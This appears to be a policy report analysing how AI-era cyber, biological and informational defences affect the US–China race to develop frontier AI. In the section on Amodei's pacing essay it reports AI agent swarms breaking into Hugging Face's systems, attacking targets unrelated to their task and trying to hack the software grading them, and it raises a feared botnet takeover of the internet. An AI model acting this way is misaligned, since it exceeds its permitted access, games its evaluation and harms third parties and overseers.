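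Patches also keep working against later models, which isn't true of every defence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race in which attackers and defenders both improve. Completely removing a dangerous function from a system protects it however capable attackers become, but defenders who rely on detecting attacks must keep up with every improvement attackers make. So a hospital that uses software to spot intruders may need regular upgrades, but it needs no new model to keep its scanners disconnected from the internet.

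Cheap models can do a good deal of the work too. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-range ones would be good enough if it broke each problem into small parts. Google built its security model on a small, inexpensive one and matched much larger models on CyberGym by running it up to five times for each report. By March 2026, before Glasswing began, the DARPA finalists had used their systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 software projects.

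All seven finalists agreed to make their systems free for anyone to use. Yet Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, others thought their own staff were good enough, and some could not get permission. The newest model would not have solved any of these problems.

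Estonia has gone further in planning for attacks that succeed. It suffered a national cyberattack in 2007 and has faced campaigns by a much larger adversary since. Raieste and colleagues, who include senior Estonian officials, propose a doctrine of six policies to make attacks "non-decisive", so that a break-in never becomes a national crisis.

1. Choose the few functions that must not fail, such as those that protect life and the financial system, and rehearse a fallback for each.
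2. Harden the digital services that everything else depends on for trust, until breaking them costs more than attackers can afford.
3. Set minimum security standards, and let a regulator suspend unsafe services.
4. Give defenders legal authority in advance, so that they can respond within hours.
5. Train reservists, students and ordinary citizens to help.
6. Tell the public the truth quickly, so that attackers gain less from fear and confusion.

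Only the fourth policy clearly benefits from having the latest AI, because it also involves defending at machine speed. A paper form that lets a clinic keep treating patients works equally well whichever country has the best model. If many countries could keep services running this way, an attacker would gain less from a lead in AI, and those countries would not need frontier models to do it.

However, people who help run Estonia's system wrote the doctrine describing it, and they do not claim to have shown that it makes the country's adversary less willing to attack. Estonia also isn't racing to build frontier models, so its experience can't show whether a country that feels safe will slow its own AI development.

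### Data that would separate the two effects

The most useful experiment would compare defenders with different models. Researchers could build several copies of a hospital's network and protect one with the newest model, one with a year-old model, and one with free tools and good basic security. They would then attack each copy with the newest model.

Suppose attackers broke into an unimproved copy 60% of the time, a copy improved with the old model 10% of the time, and a copy improved with the newest model 8% of the time. Defending with the old model would have sharply reduced what attackers could do with the best model, and defending with the newest model would have added little. If the figures were instead 60%, 50% and 8%, governments would want the newest model for their own protection.

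The American directive created a rough natural experiment. For almost three weeks in June, defenders using Anthropic's strongest models lost access to them, while people using OpenAI's kept theirs. If the organisations that lost access went on fixing flaws at nearly the same rate, a lack of the newest models was not limiting their work. The comparison would have to extend beyond June, because organisations with a backlog could have spent weeks fixing flaws they had already found.

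Investigators could also record how each successful intruder got in. Woodward and Rogoyski say that basic security failings still account for most break-ins. If that remains true as attackers get better models, defenders will have little reason to demand the newest ones. They will have more reason if a growing share of break-ins exploit flaws that older models missed. Counts of installed patches would also help, particularly for hospitals, water companies and others that are slow to update.

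Tracking what developers do would require separate figures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report how they divide their computing power between uses, confidentially if necessary. Governments could then see whether companies put a larger share into developing new models as their sales to defenders grew. A rise would prove little by itself, since developers have many other reasons to speed up. The evidence would be stronger if the companies with the most cyber-defence customers sped up more than the rest.

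## Biological and informational defences: what exists and whose fears it could ease

Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers within days, but protecting people from a new disease can take months or years. Meanwhile, biological expertise is becoming easier to get. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when a frontier model helped them. Making a weapon takes much more than a plan, and some experts think equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles for novices.

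Those trials mainly concern terrorists and lone attackers, whereas states race mostly because they fear a rival government. Biological defences could therefore save many lives without making any country less afraid of falling behind its rivals.

### Screening DNA orders

Almost anyone trying to engineer a dangerous virus would need synthetic DNA, so the firms that make it are well placed to spot attackers. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts roughly 200 firms worldwide that sell gene-length DNA. According to its *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

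Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a binding policy for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution can lose federal funding for up to five years if one of its researchers breaks the rules.

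The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers who serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports two further worries. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford says it is uncertain whether NIST, the federal agency that must test the screening tools, will get the money to do so.

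IFP modelled how much protection partial screening gives against an attacker who may give up, get caught, or try another supplier. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, because the attacker could easily find one that didn't. Screening became much more effective once coverage passed 50–60%, and IFP aims for more than 80% by 2030. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

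The new American policy may weaken that effect. Researchers need to know which suppliers have a certificate, but an attacker could use the same information to avoid them. Uncertified suppliers may screen too, but the attacker's odds would still improve. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove this problem within the United States.

China's cooperation matters more than the American rules alone. If every gene-length supplier outside China screened its orders, coverage would be 67%, short of IFP's goal. If all suppliers in China, the United States and the European Union did so, coverage would reach 69%, and the rest would have to come from other countries.

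Screening is fairly cheap. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, against $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring the United Kingdom £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to improve screening, and they accept that screening could become less robust than they once hoped.

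### Detecting an outbreak and finding its source

If prevention fails, a few days' warning can make a large difference. Suppose cases double every three days, and doctors notice an outbreak when it reaches 400 cases. If they had noticed it six days earlier, there would have been only 100.

Health officials often use a target called 7-1-7, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one, and complete the first response within another seven. Pandora Report (2026) describes how Uganda met this target during this year's outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus. Detection took six days, notification less than one, and the early response two. None of this required the most advanced AI. But a disease with milder early symptoms could spread longer before a doctor became suspicious.

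Laboratories can look for such diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater instead of testing for particular viruses. AI can help them pick out unusual sequences. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, recommends a nationwide American system with legal requirements for coverage and speed. It also proposes a trust fund to pay for monitoring over many years, since governments tend to lose interest between outbreaks.

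The next task is attribution, or working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it began. This can be slow; the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Belfer Center wants the government to turn FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. The service would use AI to recognise designed organisms and keep a library of the telltale marks that different laboratories leave.

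Better attribution could deter states as well as terrorists. In a collection from NTI, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that governments would be less likely to pursue biological weapons if they expected others to identify them and hold them to account. Attribution could also prevent mistaken accusations. For example, if an unfamiliar disease appeared in Washington soon after China announced a breakthrough in AI, some officials would suspect an attack.

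The American and Chinese governments might not accept findings from each other's laboratories. They have argued about the origin of COVID-19 since 2020. Samples that both could examine, or a laboratory that both trusted, might do more to calm a crisis than a more accurate AI model that belonged to one of them.

### Clean air, masks and vaccines

Air filters and masks can work even against an unknown disease, as in Buterin's imagined pandemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others. If cleaner indoor air cut transmission by 40%, and masks cut the remaining transmission by 30%, each would infect 0.84 others on average and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure alone would be enough. Against a disease that normally spreads to four others, the two together would only slow the outbreak, though that could still gain time for a vaccine.

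The United States is not ready to do this on a large scale. IFP expects the response to an attack in the near future would look much like the COVID-19 response, with lockdowns and a long wait for vaccines. The Belfer Center's main recommendations include funding to supply protective equipment quickly, but they don't mention indoor air. AI adds little to either defence, so neither raises demand for more capable models.

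AI can help more with vaccines and drugs, but design is rarely the slowest step. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. Even a perfect AI designer would therefore have saved very little time with COVID-19. The first mRNA vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's sequence was published. Low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP.

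The Belfer Center therefore concentrates on the steps after design. It wants major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, and biotechnology companies to reserve capacity for emergencies, as American airlines do with some of their aircraft. These measures would also help against natural diseases, so the money wouldn't be wasted if nobody ever attacked.

Drug design has changed quickly. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) estimates that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. A small team can now make progress on a treatment with far less testing, but the same improvement could also help a small team that wants to cause harm.

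Kaelber argues that the most important AI tools for this work are not chatbots. If so, governments have less reason to want the newest general-purpose model for biological defence than for cyber defence, but also less reason to slow such models down. Kaelber thinks that slowing them would probably not forestall biological threats as it would cyber threats, and that the core of a biological defence should be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

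### The Belfer Center's plan to deter attackers

*Deterrence by Resilience*, by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and J. Michael McQuade, considers both states and smaller groups as potential attackers. It argues that AI, cheap DNA and automated laboratories are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes once had, and that neither threatening punishment nor trying to block attacks is enough any longer. Its goal is to make every potential attacker doubt that a biological attack would work, spread widely or bring a strategic advantage.

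Their plan has six stages: prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term resilience. Prevention includes safety tests for AI models as well as DNA screening. Readiness means arranging factories and contracts in advance to give the response what they call a "warm start". Each stage helps the others. For example, early detection leaves more time to make a vaccine, and good attribution makes threats of punishment more believable.

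A state has reason to take such defences seriously, because it might gain nothing from an attack, its rival might identify it and retaliate, and the disease might spread back to its own people. A small group may care less about these risks. Some groups might give up if they no longer expected to cause a pandemic, but others would be satisfied with a few deaths and widespread panic.

The Belfer Center's plan would also draw the United States further into competition with China. It describes American leadership in AI and biotechnology as a foundation of biosecurity. It proposes a national institute with its own computing power to develop frontier AI for biology, and subsidies to reduce American dependence on Chinese drug ingredients. But it also recommends talks with China about the spread of dangerous biotechnology, similar to past talks about nuclear terrorism. A rival could reasonably see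 the plan as both a defence programme and an attempt to get ahead.

### How large is the attackers' advantage?

Bengio and colleagues base their statement that biology currently favours offence on a single study, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (RAND, 2025). In it, Casey Aveggio and colleagues examine five asymmetries between attackers and defenders and find that four favour the attacker.

- Diseases spread faster than defenders can develop, test and distribute treatments.
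- Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting a population from it.
- An attacker chooses one pathogen, place and time, while defenders must prepare for many.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly, but a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defenders, because governments and companies have more money, better laboratories and no need to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

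Many participants at an April 2026 workshop held by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought the United States was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever (CGSR, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology. In a passage quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, he adds that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

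Still, a list of asymmetries doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed, and good defences can change some of those asymmetries. Filters work against many airborne diseases at once, so defenders don't have to prepare for each one separately. Reporting suspicious DNA orders means that failure has worse consequences for attackers.

Suppose a group has a 25% chance of success each time it tries. If it can try four times, its chance of succeeding at least once is 68%. But if the police have a 50% chance of catching the group after each failure, that falls to 39%, even though each attempt is as likely to work as before. For similar reasons, Sentinel Bio wants better ways to pass warnings to the police.

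The balance also depends on who is attacking. A government has a population to protect from the disease and a known location that can be attacked in retaliation, while a secretive group may have neither. So biological weapons could give a terrorist an advantage while offering very little to a state that wants to win a war.

### Terrorists, rival states and the race

In the two-country game, a defence that works only against terrorists makes restraint harder to sustain, because it reduces the shared harm but not the prize gap.

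Biodefence could ease fear of a rival. A state with better AI might develop a disease together with a vaccine for its own people, which would reduce the risk of the disease spreading among them. If other countries could produce their own vaccines quickly, that advantage would be short-lived. The threat seems remote, but leaders may fear this kind of surprise from a rival far ahead in AI.

The other way involves models that anyone can download. Chinese companies lead in these, and users can remove many of their safeguards. American officials may therefore worry about Chinese progress even if they don't expect the Chinese government to attack, because a terrorist could use a Chinese model. DNA screening and vaccines would make that threat less frightening. They would equally protect China from people misusing American models.

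Slowing either country's frontier models would leave some dangerous tools in circulation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that 23% of the most capable AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Defences outside the models are useful because they still work after the models have spread.

A critic could reply that biological terrorism is one of the few dangers both Washington and Beijing want to prevent, so reducing it would remove a reason to cooperate. After a recent summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talking about AI safety, including misuse by terrorists. Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants biosecurity high on the agenda. If vaccines and filters worked perfectly, those talks might seem unnecessary.

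The loss could matter if the countries were close to a race. Suppose the temptation to race is 16 and the shared harm is 20, including 6 from biological terrorism. Restraint is stable because the harm exceeds the temptation. If defences removed 5 of the 6, the harm would fall to 15 and each country would have a reason to speed up.

But cooperation against terrorists does not require restraining AI. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a joint letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. These companies compete fiercely, but they could agree on this partly because the rules would fall on DNA suppliers. Governments could likewise work together on screening while racing as fast as before. If so, ending that cooperation once it was no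 longer needed would remove little restraint on the race.

DNA screening also differs from a national vaccine stockpile because no country can make it work worldwide on its own. A third of gene-length suppliers are in China, so the United States has a lasting reason to seek Chinese help. Commercial incentives may bring some of that help without diplomacy. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening in this way. That would make everyone safer, but it would give the two governments little practice in trusting each other.

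These effects are probably small compared with what governments expect to gain from AI in the economy and in war, and they are hard to estimate. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) warn that AI can improve both defences and weapons, which complicates older ideas about arms races. Their five expert workshops produced a list of questions to study, including how defence affects a race.

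### How persuasive is AI?

Informational defences might reduce a different fear, that a rival with better AI could manipulate voters or leaders. In experiments, AI can change people's minds, but often by no more than human writers can. Bengio and colleagues collected the following results, among others. The effects are in percentage points, and researchers measured them in different ways.

| What the researchers tried to change | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of people |
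|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers to trivia questions, through conversation** | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| **Views on policy, through written messages** | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| **Views on policy, through conversation** | 76,977 | 12 | Not tested |
| **Political beliefs, through propaganda articles** | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |

In the propaganda experiment, human-written articles from real covert campaigns did slightly better than AI-written ones. The trivia experiment found a larger advantage for AI, but people probably give up a guess about trivia more easily than a political loyalty.

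A lead in AI also seems to bring only a small advantage in persuasion. One study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. On that estimate, a country that trained its model with three times as much computing power as its rival would gain less than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade can add more, so a determined government wouldn't necessarily need the most capable model.

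Influence outside the laboratory depends heavily on getting people to see a message, which often costs more than writing it. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns found little evidence that people shared the campaigns' content widely. Only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. A country that controls a popular app may therefore be a greater threat than one with a slightly better language model.

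This could change if people come to depend on AI for advice and friendship. Tens of millions already use companion apps, and longer, more personal conversations seem to make AI more persuasive. A foreign company that ran such an app could influence its users for years, and experiments with only a few messages can't measure the effect of such long exposure.

### Labels, corrections and AI fact-checking

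Warning labels help people recognise fake videos, but people still miss most of them. In one study, labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%. Detection software performs about 50% worse on real-world examples than on the collections researchers usually use to test it.

Provenance labels record where a picture or recording came from. A camera can add a digital signature when it takes a photograph, or an AI system can add a hidden watermark when it generates an image. Skilled forgers can remove watermarks, so a missing watermark proves little. A valid signature from a known camera is more useful, although it can't show whether the person being recorded was telling the truth.

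Social media users can also write corrections. On X, for example, volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and a note appears if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but agreement takes time. If 60% of a post's readers see it before a note appears, even a perfectly convincing note can reach only the other 40% as they read the post.

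AI can correct false beliefs in conversation. In a study of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, three exchanges with an AI model reduced their belief by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a general warning label can't do. This is encouraging for defenders, but the participants had agreed to talk to the model. Someone who distrusts its maker might refuse, especially if the maker is in a rival country.

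It is also unclear whether AI is better at spreading true beliefs or false ones. If it is equally good at both, a more capable model will help propagandists about as much as fact-checkers. The newest model would then be valuable to whichever side reached people first, which could encourage a government to stay ahead.

### Would governments fear each other less?

Better informational defences would slow the race only if fear of manipulation were one of its causes. An American official who worries about losing a war or an industry to China would still worry even if every fake video were labelled. Some exaggerated fears also come from real statements by domestic politicians and companies, which authentication tools would not flag.

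Influence campaigns about the race itself could be more dangerous. For example, a third country might forge a document showing that a Chinese laboratory was weeks from superintelligence. If American leaders believed it, they might approve a rushed project or threaten an attack. Forged speech is already convincing, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

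Governments can defend against this kind of forgery without advanced AI by agreeing on official channels, digitally signing important messages and calling back on a known line. These measures can't show whether an authentic message is true. If Beijing denied that it had made a breakthrough, Washington could confirm that the denial came from Beijing but still wouldn't know whether to believe it.

Secrecy probably causes most misjudgements of a rival's progress, and exposing forgeries won't reveal what is happening inside its laboratories. In the late 1950s, many American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that it had only a few, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

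Accurate information can make a race more dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this happens when a small lead is likely to decide the outcome and the information reveals that two states are almost level. It would therefore be safest to reveal a rival's true progress after other defences have made that progress less threatening.

The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about either effect on governments. They measured what individuals believed or did after reading a message or talking to a model, and none of those in the table measured support for faster AI development. A formal model also cannot show how tired officials would react during a crisis.

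A crisis exercise could test both effects. Every team would receive the same mixture of true and forged reports about a rival's AI. Some teams would also get a reliable way to authenticate the reports, and others would get inspectors inside the rival's laboratories. If the teams with authentication spotted the forgeries but still ordered a crash programme, while the teams with inspectors waited, secrecy would be a more important problem than forgery.

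## What governments and developers have said and done as defences improved

In September 2026 the heads of three competing American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, publicly agreed that frontier development should slow down. President Trump refused, and by the end of the month all three companies had signed a White House agreement that sets no limit on the speed of development. One would expect some leaders to cite better protection as a reason for slowing down if it makes them less inclined to race, and as a reason for carrying on if it makes them bolder.

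Public statements are an imperfect guide to motives, because a president is talking to voters and a company preparing to sell shares is talking to investors. They also can't show what the speaker would have done if defences had been weaker. Decisions that lose the speaker money or staff are better evidence, and there are a few examples.

### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, so progress has been much faster since the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the technology. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that graded it. Amodei worries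 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He argues for slowing down because protection is weak and "risk prevention" needs time to keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. He sees little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

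Most of this work would happen inside AI companies, but Anthropic had made a similar argument about society in June. According to Scientific American, it suggested a global mechanism, loosely modelled on nuclear missile agreements, for slowing or pausing AI development so that society could catch up. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

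Someone who wants to slow down because protection is lagging has less reason to do so once protection catches up. Suppose the safety work for a new kind of model takes 24 months. A company that could build the model in 12 would have to wait a year, or only three months if better methods cut the safety work to 15. Better protection would have sped up development, as critics of resilience predict, but the model would still arrive with all the safety work done. This is much less worrying than a government taking more risk because it expects to survive a disaster. It is close to the pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms develop only as fast as a rising safety threshold allows.

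Societal defences would answer only part of Amodei's case. Keeping most computers well patched would make it harder for a swarm to build a botnet, but it wouldn't help anyone understand an AI that was improving itself.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has started to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify compliance.

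In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its successors. But Amodei still rejects a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also has a defensive reason to keep building, since he expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

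### Who gains from a slower race

Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, days after dismissing an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction as a "psy op". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and said that pacing had been a leading topic inside his company for weeks.

The Chinese business publication 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指*, suspects commercial motives behind Anthropic's call for restraint. The company's revenue growth had slowed shortly before it planned to go public, and the call would make slower growth look like discipline. It would also give competitors a respectable reason to spend less on computing power. Embedded evaluators might also work like a banking licence, helping Anthropic win customers in finance and medicine.

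Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that this leads others to race too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American in June that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

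These criticisms justify examining what the companies have done, but they don't show that the danger is invented. 锦缎 itself concludes that the leaders may have seen a real danger and also want to make their lead permanent. Amodei is asking for laws that would bind his own company, whereas many people who talk about a race with China want lighter regulation.

In early April, Anthropic began moving many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company said its exposure to attack "was growing faster than our defenses", according to Gizmodo. Where necessary, this work took priority over other work, including research. Defence can therefore slow development, because the same people can't do both jobs. The slowdown may not last, since a company can hire more engineers. This effort also protected Anthropic's own systems rather than hospitals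 or power stations.

OpenAI's record on caution is mixed. Zahn (2026) reports in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* that Altman cut back the company's AI development in September and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that it launched a range of more independent AI products on 29 September. The *New York Times* reported the same day that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

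OpenAI called for better societal defences that month. It wanted governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities and threats. Such channels would be useful however fast AI develops. In June, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI had argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation.

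### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. The signatories made four commitments.

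1. Each company will monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. This includes checking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and preventing models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
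4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). For now, the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

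A board committee could use an evaluator's unfavourable report to delay a model, but the accord leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes and has no common rule on computing power like Gan's. Its four commitments also don't make a hospital or a water company better able to withstand an attack.

The signatories did not agree on how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump had also pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail. Such remarks come closest to what critics of resilience fear, because they treat protection already in place as a reason not to demand more. But Trump had ruled out a slowdown before anyone signed the accord, so it can't have been the original cause of his position, though it may have made that position easier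 to defend.

### The same lead, two conclusions

President Xi had visited Washington days before the accord. He said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents and a channel for talks about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

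But the day after the White House announced the channel, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and that a leader doesn't "open it up" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On the morning of the 29th, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (Alper and Rozen, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, 2026). Gillund (2026) reports in *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* that Trump again rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety after meeting the company leaders.

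The administration was therefore talking to China about AI safety in the same week that the president said he didn't want to work with China on AI. He may not regard a hotline as cooperation, or he may have wanted to sound tough to an American audience. Either way, his public remarks alone would give a misleading picture of American policy.

His stated reasons suggest that better defences would not have changed his mind. He talked about keeping America's lead and helping its companies, which vaccines and patched networks do little to achieve. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that a moratorium or heavy regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". In these remarks, neither man mentioned a Chinese attack that defences might stop.

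Trump also called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". In the two-country game, a government that believes this puts the shared harm, c, close to zero. Suppose it puts c at 1, and a country that holds back has a 30% chance of winning against a rival that accelerates. The government would then have reason to hold back only if the prize gap fell below 5. If it put c at 20, any gap up to 100 would be small enough. Defences that made a disaster less harmful could hardly embolden a government that already expects little harm, but defences that protected the loser would have to be extraordinarily good to make it slow down.

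Trump wants to preserve the American lead, while Amodei would give up some of it for safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. A lead is a different kind of security from a strong defence, but this disagreement shows that a government's sense of security does little by itself to determine how fast it moves. Its speed also depends on what it wants to do with that security.

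China could read Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep it in second place, because the plan combines a slowdown with limits on chip exports to China. 锦缎 describes speed limits and containment as parts of the same strategy, and adds that the plan also targets distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. This is a commentator's view, not Beijing's, but it shows why a promise to slow down may not reassure a country that would have to accept staying behind.

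Xi's remark about human control doesn't commit China to any particular pace either. While the two governments talked, Beijing was also using open-source AI to win over other countries. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have declared how much AI matters to them in global competition. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds in its title that each country sees the other as the problem.

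Rival governments can easily agree on AI principles that do not require them to hold back. All G20 members, including China and Russia, have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework that the United States supported. It encourages governments to regulate AI lightly and avoid creating new agencies to do so. This is consistent with the US position in February, when it rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

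The American public is more cautious. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. These figures suggest that many people would support a slowdown because protection is poor, but don't show whether they would still support one if they felt well protected.

### When companies hold a model back

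Developers have delayed general release so that defenders could prepare, most clearly when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to let them find flaws before America's adversaries could. Delaying release does not necessarily slow development, since a company can train its next model while defenders use the current one.

An executive order that Trump signed in June asks developers to let the US government review certain frontier models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The review is voluntary. Even if officials passed everything they learned to open-source maintainers on the first day, the maintainers would have time to patch only about 90 flaws at the rate they were fixing the ones Anthropic had reported.

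The government can also discourage defensive work. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June, dozens of security leaders warned that the decision might weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said it had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If companies expect trouble for building powerful defensive tools, they may put less effort into them without slowing their other work.

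Rivals have another reason to distrust defensive models. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If so, the company was helping fix software used worldwide while also helping one government attack its adversaries. Chinese officials who knew this would find it hard to treat even a purely defensive programme as harmless.

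A promise to wait for defenders also depends on the developer's willingness to release late, and a delay protects much less once a competitor has released an equally capable model. The policies that Brundage described already let the leading labs relax their safeguards if others do. If every company expects a competitor to release early, none has much reason to plan a long delay, and the company least willing to wait determines when the others release.

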